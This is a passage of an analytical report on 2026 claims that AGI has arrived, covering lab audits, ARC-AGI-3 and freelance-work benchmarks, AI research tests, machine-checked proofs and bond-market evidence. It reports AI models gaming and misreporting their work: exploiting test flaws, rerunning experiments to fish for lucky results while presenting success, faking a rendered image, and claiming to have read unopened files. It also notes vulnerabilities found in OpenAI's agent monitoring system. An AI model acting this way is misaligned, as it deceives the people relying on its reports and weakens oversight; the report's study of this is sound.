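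Anthropic also cancelled one of METR's checks halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. Such conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid while few people are qualified to do this work and the laboratories want to hire them.

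Evaluators can learn a lot in less time if the question is narrow. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this. One working example proves that a weakness exists, but three weeks of searching could not have proved that there were none. A claim that transformative AI has arrived is more like a claim that a system has no weaknesses, because it covers a whole range of abilities. A few weeks of testing would be more likely to refute it than to confirm it.

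| Outside check | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | The institute, within the access it gets | Taxpayers | The institute and the company |
| Short private tests before release | The evaluator, working largely from company data | Nobody pays a fee | The evaluator, after the company has reviewed and edited the text |
| Reviews of risk reports | The company, by writing the report | Usually the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, subject to redaction and in one case a veto |
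| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluator, though the company can refuse a check | The evaluator's donors; Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |
| Proposed compulsory audits | A regulator or an independent body | Undecided | Depends on the law |

### Proposals for audits

The critic of OpenAI's red line wants the company to supply evidence and independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who made the bet with Marcus, and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. By that standard, even METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a fairly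 modest audit. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its policy's procedures, but not on whether its conclusions were right.

Auditors' independence depends on who chooses and pays them as well as on their honesty. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

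METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it avoids the most obvious part of this problem. But it needs access to do its work, and the laboratories decide whether to grant it. METR notes that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. A law that gave auditors a right of access would remove that pressure, much as the common fund did in Gujarat, provided that the companies did not also choose the auditor.

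## What happened when outsiders tested recent claims?

Auditors need a laboratory's permission to study its private work, but anyone can test a model that is sold to the public. Outsiders have tested the models behind the 2026 arrival claims on puzzles, paid work and AI research, and have examined AI-written mathematics. The models have done extremely well on problems with definite answers and much less well on open-ended work.

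### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small, hand-designed games that players have to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation set that baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They earned about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and nobody played the same game twice. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one of the games failed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How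 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average tester would score about 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% is therefore much better at these games than most people.

In March 2026, Huang told Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI". Around that time, the best of the leading models on an interactive reasoning benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). This did not strictly refute Huang, because he had accepted a definition of AGI about founding a company, but it is hard to reconcile with any definition that includes learning something new.

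In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize foundation reviewed recordings of slightly later models to see what went wrong. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed that one button turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should combine the two to copy a pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook a puzzle about keys for the arcade game Breakout. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, said that spring that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor, and such an improvement came within months.

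| Result | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the benchmark's launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

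The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists Astra at its adapter score, so the set-ups were probably similar. Models from other companies were still far behind. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and a DeepSeek model scored 6% in October.

### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI was puzzled in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It traced much of the problem to the standard harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on every turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary.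 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with the standard harness and with the adapter that preserves its reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so memory evidently mattered more in these games than longer reasoning.

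The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model then faces the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should succeed under them. But a person who forgot their plans after every move would also play badly, so 62.7% probably understates what a customer can get from Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use.

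OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its previous model, Sol, was more misleading than the 99.9% score itself. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, put that score next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and mentioned Astra's different harness in a footnote. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The nearest figure for Sol with reasoning preserved is 38.3%, on the public games. Both comparisons show that Astra improved greatly, but by less than the launch post implied. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from July, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Anyone who uses this benchmark to date the arrival of AGI to 3 September is therefore relying partly on a change in the software around the models.

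With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation admitted it had been wrong to expect people to remain more efficient. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard. Scores below 1% had been strong evidence against the claim, and Astra's result removed that evidence.

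A broader test showed much less change. On an index of many benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and about five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

### Launch figures that kept changing

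OpenAI also revised figures in the launch post after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several numbers had changed within three hours. Most later went back to their original values.

| Figure | First copy, 3 September | Three hours later | 4 September | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
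| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same mathematics test | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Lowering rivals' mathematics scores made Astra look better, but other edits helped rivals. Two Anthropic models, for instance, gained on a medical benchmark and kept their gains. OpenAI explained that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. This is plausible, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are common. But two points of noise matter far more for an error rate of 4% than for a score of 97%. The Stanford researchers Anka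 Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contained. Luck could easily turn 4% into 2% on a test of 100 questions, but would be very unlikely to do so on a test of several thousand.

Outside benchmarks can have ties to the company too. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it highlighted a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development, and that its maker, Epoch AI, had not disclosed this until the day of the presentation.

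Even an independent tester has to make choices that can largely determine the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out (with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400). METR did not treat any of the three as a reliable measure of the model's ability, though an insider could have quoted any of them truthfully.

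### The tests that nobody has run

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game itself, and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, the only evidence the Society could cite came from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a physical body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

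The society also included the ten tasks on which Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had bet. After the launch, Marcus wrote in a comment quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. That may already be out of date for one task, which is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the model had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A single proof doesn't show that the model can handle arbitrary ones, but this is among the hardest examples anyone could have picked.

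Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks in his bet with Brundage look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Marcus and Brundage published the list in 2024, so he did not invent it in response to Astra. But the complaint about difficulty is partly fair. Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help. Very few people could do even one of these, and an AI that could do only the other seven tasks would still fall short of the eight that Marcus and Brundage require. The list is a fair test of whether Brundage wins his bet, but failing it would not show that a system is less capable than an ordinary person.

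### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, and the Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing that definition. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including floor plans, animations and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

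In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by July 2026. In November Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra.

The charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work, and Astra equalled a professional on only about one project in five, so it falls well short of that definition. The index also leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge, which favours AI. Even Fable 5.2 failed on more than half of the projects. But it scored more than sixteen times as high as the best AI thirteen months earlier, so anyone who uses this test to deny that AGI has arrived should keep checking new results.

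Part of the rise came from better conditions for the agents. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The July tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the working agent's output until it approved the work or the money ran out. This is a fair test of what AI can do now, but it makes the models' own improvement look larger than it was.

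The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, adjusted to match human ratings of older models. The judge passed far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom with realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured shape and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, which only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed.

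A much higher score would still not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing. Their employer, Epoch AI, later tested models on its own regular work, from graphic design to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Fable 5.1 averaged 65%. The gap between this and Astra's 21% on freelance projects is smaller than it looks, because Epoch gave credit for each requirement a model met. A report that was two-thirds right earned two-thirds of the marks, even though a freelance client would have sent it back.

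### AI research

Some insiders go beyond claims about paid work and say that AI is starting to improve itself. To do that without people, AI would have to not only write code but also invent better ways of building AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper.

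On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. This fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for its method slowing down training and excluded gains made outside the rules. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods it already knew. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which is effectively zero.

Both models described their work as a success. When they could not find a real improvement, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This raises the reported score because results vary by chance. Even if a method is useless, the best of ten runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true score. The models' private reasoning shows that they did this knowingly, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up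 mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

The newer models' training data probably included the human technique. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique, but did not mention where the idea came from. Even with this advantage, it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reached a similar result with a different method. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central question of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help. But Buntz reports that they stuck with weak hypotheses and made poor use of criticism, and that the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, one of them strongly. One training technique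 and two papers are a small sample. Epoch also stresses that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might "totally fail". The dates made this more useful than most insiders' forecasts, but Altman did not say how to tell whether a system counted as a research intern.

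The best evidence that OpenAI met its target comes from the summer of 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own and from fairly vague instructions, a job that might be given to a good intern. OpenAI also said that the amount of text its models produced per researcher had more than doubled, but this measures how much people use the models, and Epoch's agents produced plenty of text too. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI rated none of them "High" for self-improvement, but a model could miss that level and still match an intern, because "High" requires the ability of a mid-career engineer. Astra came out in the month of the deadline, and the launch post does not mention an intern. Without a definition, neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether it met the target.

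### From the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI companies have made both embarrassing and impressive claims about mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that tracks more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems that had been open for decades and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted his post.

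As with polywater, the observers had misidentified something real. GPT-5 was evidently good at finding forgotten proofs in obscure journals, which is useful. But Weil announced the result before anyone at OpenAI had emailed Bloom, and an email would have prevented the mistake.

The proofs of 2026 are far more significant. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in a blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The VNP problem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers with the same formula as the better-known determinant, except that every minus sign becomes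 a plus. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the new proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent, as researchers had suspected since the 1970s.

Nobody can explain these results as solutions found in forgotten papers, because Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis each carried a million-dollar prize and generations of mathematicians had looked for a solution.

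### What a proof checker leaves to people

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a proof checker. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, then checks that each step applies one of a few permitted rules to something already established, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Because the kernel checks every line in the same way, this part of the review doesn't depend on a human referee, who might get tired or trust a famous author.

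Repeated attempts don't weaken this protection. Epoch's agents could make a useless training method look good by running it repeatedly, but Lean rejects every faulty proof, however many an AI submits.

The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are defined as natural numbers, which don't go below zero, so a careless author can state a theorem about subtraction that is true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. For Navier–Stokes, a reader must check that the fluid moves in three dimensions, since mathematicians solved the two-dimensional problem decades ago. A solver of the official problem may prove either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down, but only the breakdown versions allow an outside force to act on the fluid. For VP ≠ VNP, the number system matters because in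 one where 1 + 1 = 0, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

Such a mismatch occurred in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. The proof was correct, but the version it proved was easier than the one Erdős and three colleagues had published in 1996, which stayed open. Checking a statement is far less work than checking a proof. A theorem and its definitions may take up a page or two even when the proof runs to many thousands of lines, and specialists can read them in an afternoon. They should also check the axioms the proof relies on, which Lean can list.

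The kernel also can't show who did the work. OpenAI's launch post announces that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the limit to 240 from 246, where it had stood for more than a decade. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the new limit, which could mean that Astra had the main idea or carried out experts' plan. The company published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so readers can't follow it from start to finish to find out which.

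Discovering a proof and translating one into Lean are also different achievements. Anthropic's model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Astra checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but a stronger, unreleased model had found it. To judge what an AI contributed, outsiders would need the complete record of prompts and attempts, including failed ones. Solving three of 500 famous problems would still be astonishing, but it would suggest a less reliable model than solving three of three.

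### Trust in the claims that nobody can check

OpenAI went from the Erdős mistake to the solution of Navier–Stokes in less than a year. A company with this record might seem to have earned some trust when it says that AGI has arrived.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof says less than it seems to about whether the company can be trusted. Readers don't need to trust a company to accept a proof that Lean has checked, so publishing one reveals little about how careful the company is when nobody can catch its mistakes. OpenAI had good reason to be careful with this proof, because thousands of mathematicians would look for an error. Within days of disclosing the proof, OpenAI had published a hallucination rate that halved and then doubled again, from a test whose size it did not reveal.

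The proofs are better evidence about the models than about their makers. A system that can solve Navier–Stokes has reasoning ability that most sceptics did not expect this decade, and some of that ability surely helps elsewhere. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts and have a computer mark every one. Nothing can mark an advertising film or a choice of research project as easily or reliably. Outsiders found the models weakest at these kinds of work, and the AI judge overrated them there by a factor of two to three.

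In such work, the models' own reports are also unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of files containing planted defects. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed almost twice as many defects in the runs where they made such false claims as in those where they opened every file.

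Insiders depend on reports like these more than anyone else, because AI now writes most of their code and runs many of their experiments. A manager who read only Sol's account of its new training technique would have believed that AI had made a discovery, and could have told the public so in good faith.

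## Would the economy and the markets show it?

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so outsiders can test a claim that it has arrived by checking economic statistics, without access to a laboratory. They couldn't test a claim about ability this way, because a model can be capable even if hardly anyone uses it. If transformative AI has arrived, the economy should grow faster, and people should produce more per hour of work. Interest rates should probably move before either of these, because lenders and borrowers act on what they expect.

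Employment should change too, though the direction is less clear. Steam and electricity destroyed whole trades while the total number of jobs grew, so steady employment wouldn't refute a claim of transformation. An ordinary recession also raises unemployment, so a rise wouldn't prove the claim. Stronger evidence would be companies producing more software or translations every year with far fewer programmers or translators.

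### Productivity in 2026

American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the Second World War. At this rate, output per hour doubles in 33 years, compared with a little over seven years at 10% annual growth.

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a figure that someone who believes the transformation has begun could cite. But 3.6% is an annual rate, which assumes the quarter's pace lasts all year, and productivity actually rose about 0.9% in those three months. It grew 2.1% over the whole year, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate. Quarterly figures also vary a lot, and the rate in manufacturing was just 0.3%. Before these figures came out, The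 Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argued that excitement about productivity rested more on expectations than on hard data. That still seems right, though several more quarters like the last one would change that.

Overall economic growth is a less reliable guide, because building data centres adds to it whether or not anyone later uses them profitably. Roytburg reports that the largest cloud computing companies are investing about 2% of GDP a year.

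### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this rate should be much higher if investors expect transformative AI soon.

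If people become confident that they will be several times richer in ten years, they have less reason to save, and many will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, the real interest rate rises. It also rises if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they then have no reason to save for later. So the argument doesn't depend on whether investors expect AI to go well.

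The simplest version is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The term ρ measures people's impatience, which Chow and colleagues set at 1%. A yearly chance of extinction adds roughly that chance to ρ. The term σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, and Chow and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark. At that value, the real rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth.

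| Expected growth per person | Real rate if σ = 0.5 | Real rate if σ = 1 | Real rate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative only if it raises world growth above 30% a year or causes extinction, which is stricter than most definitions. But even 10% growth would be extraordinary for a rich country. Roytburg reports that Altman and Amodei have talked about growth of 5%, 10% or more.

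The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With the benchmark values, that implies investors expect ordinary growth of just under 2% a year over the next decade. At that yield, a bond that will pay $100 in today's money in ten years costs about $75. At 11%, the yield the formula gives for 10% growth, it would cost about $35. Anyone sure of 10% growth and of the formula should expect such bonds to lose more than half their value, and could make a lot of money by betting against them.

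This calculation treats the future as certain, and dropping that assumption changes the result a lot. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth throughout the decade, and otherwise expect 2%. With the benchmark values, the ten-year rate would be about 3.6%, compared with 3% if they saw no chance of a boom. At even odds it would be about 6.2%. A small chance of a boom raises the rate only modestly because a safe bond is worth most to people in the future where they have stayed relatively poor, so that future counts for more in the bond's price. Even if everyone were certain of a boom, one that started in the ninth year would raise the decade's average growth rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Today's rates are therefore hard to reconcile with a general belief that rapid growth has started, but they are compatible with many investors taking the possibility seriously.

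Chow and colleagues also examined past data on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when people expected faster growth. Other economists, who measured real rates differently or used shorter-term rates, have found a weak or even negative relationship. No rich country in these data was growing at close to 10%, so applying Chow and colleagues' finding to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

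The rule can also fail in theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a related exception for new goods. If AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may badly want more money to pay for them, even if they are much richer than today, so it would make sense to save now. Rates would then stay low despite rapid growth.

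### Why real rates have risen anyway

Real rates have climbed by three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg. Much of the rise is a return to normal, because ten-year real yields were below zero in 2021, when central banks were holding rates down after the pandemic. The rule of thumb would imply an enormous three to four extra points of growth if AI had caused the whole rise.

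*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the further rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates, not expected inflation. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and more of it to inflation and government deficits (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026).

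*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) describes how AI companies' borrowing also pushes up interest rates. A company that sells bonds to build a data centre competes with other borrowers for the same savings, even if the data centre turns out to be useless. Part of any "AI effect" on interest rates therefore reflects how much the industry is spending, and is weak evidence of whether its products will transform anything.

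### Bond yields around model releases

To separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The latest version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if good news about AI raises expected growth.

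Many other things moved bonds in those three years, so the economists also picked random dates within each year, 5,000 times over, and measured yields around them. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, the change around random dates was as extreme as the real one only about 4% of the time, even after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

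The economists then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress. This result remained statistically significant when the economists dropped any single release, but not when they dropped certain pairs or trios.

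The fall in yields is hard to explain. The most obvious explanation is that the releases disappointed investors, and Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest rate argument, told Fortune that the pattern would suggest this. But yields did not fall most around the releases that set timelines back, as they should have if investors were disappointed. The drop in expected growth would also have to be very large. In a simple model, each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, so 30 of them would have removed about one and a half points, most of the growth that anyone expected. Each release could instead have made investors less afraid of extinction, but the required change is even larger. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the model's assumptions implausible.

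Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields. Caleb Maresca of New York University suggests that AI may enrich people who own shares while making workers poorer. If people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, they will save more, and rates will fall even as the economy booms. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by arguing that AI makes the wealthy wealthier and that they save most of what they gain. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields are bad news for AI. With Hanno Lustig, they have proposed that faster growth would make the government's debts easier to repay and its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against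 a US default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against that explanation.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Daniel Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the comparison rests on few releases.

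Andrews and Farboodi's study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It also weakens the argument from low interest rates, because if economists can't agree whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, they can't be confident that a low yield means investors expect little from it. Today's rates are compatible with an expected boom only if Maresca's result holds in the real world, and nobody has shown that it does. Still, the 2.91% is only moderate evidence against an insider's claim, not a refutation.

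### What shares did after Huang's declarations

When Huang told Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%. On 8 September, the first day of trading after he wrote that "AGI has arrived", they fell 2%. Both are ordinary daily movements for Nvidia. Also on 8 September, shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power, rose 15%, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

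Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought investors were selling Nvidia to buy companies more closely tied to OpenAI because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. If he is right, these price changes reflect which company was ahead, not whether AGI exists. Huang's post also gave investors no new evidence, so they had no reason to change their minds on that question.

Even a true and surprising announcement might not raise share prices. If a company will pay $5 a share next year, the payment grows by 2% a year and investors demand a return of 7%, the share is worth $5 divided by 5% (7% minus 2%), or $100. If AI raises the growth rate to 10% but interest rates rise just as much, so that investors demand 15%, the share is still worth $100. If they demand 17%, it is worth about $71. Competition could also hold down profits, and Halperin compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Uber and Lyft,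 which earn money but not on the scale of Google. Fear of a catastrophe would push share prices down further. In September neither of the two leading laboratories was on the stock market, although Anthropic has since listed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares, or in the wider American stock market, around the 30 releases they studied.

### Investors can be late or uninformed

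In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that real rates were low either because transformative AI was probably decades away or because investors were badly underestimating it. Professional investors have missed large and visible changes before. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, when Covid-19 had already shut down a Chinese province and was spreading abroad.

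Someone who knows that bonds are mispriced can't easily correct the price. *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026) puts the market for US government bonds at $32 trillion, so a few thousand well-informed people have little effect on it. If they bet that the world will end and are right, they can't collect. A bet that rates will rise can also lose money for years before it pays off. In October, yields fell sharply because falling AI shares sent frightened investors into bonds, and anyone who had bet against bonds because of AI would have lost money.

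Investors also may not know what insiders know. If a laboratory had built something extraordinary and kept it secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography, bond prices would not reflect it. Some information does seem to get out, since yields in Andrews and Farboodi's study began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when outside testers sometimes already had the model. But this reply doesn't help defend a claim about Astra, because Astra has been on sale since September.

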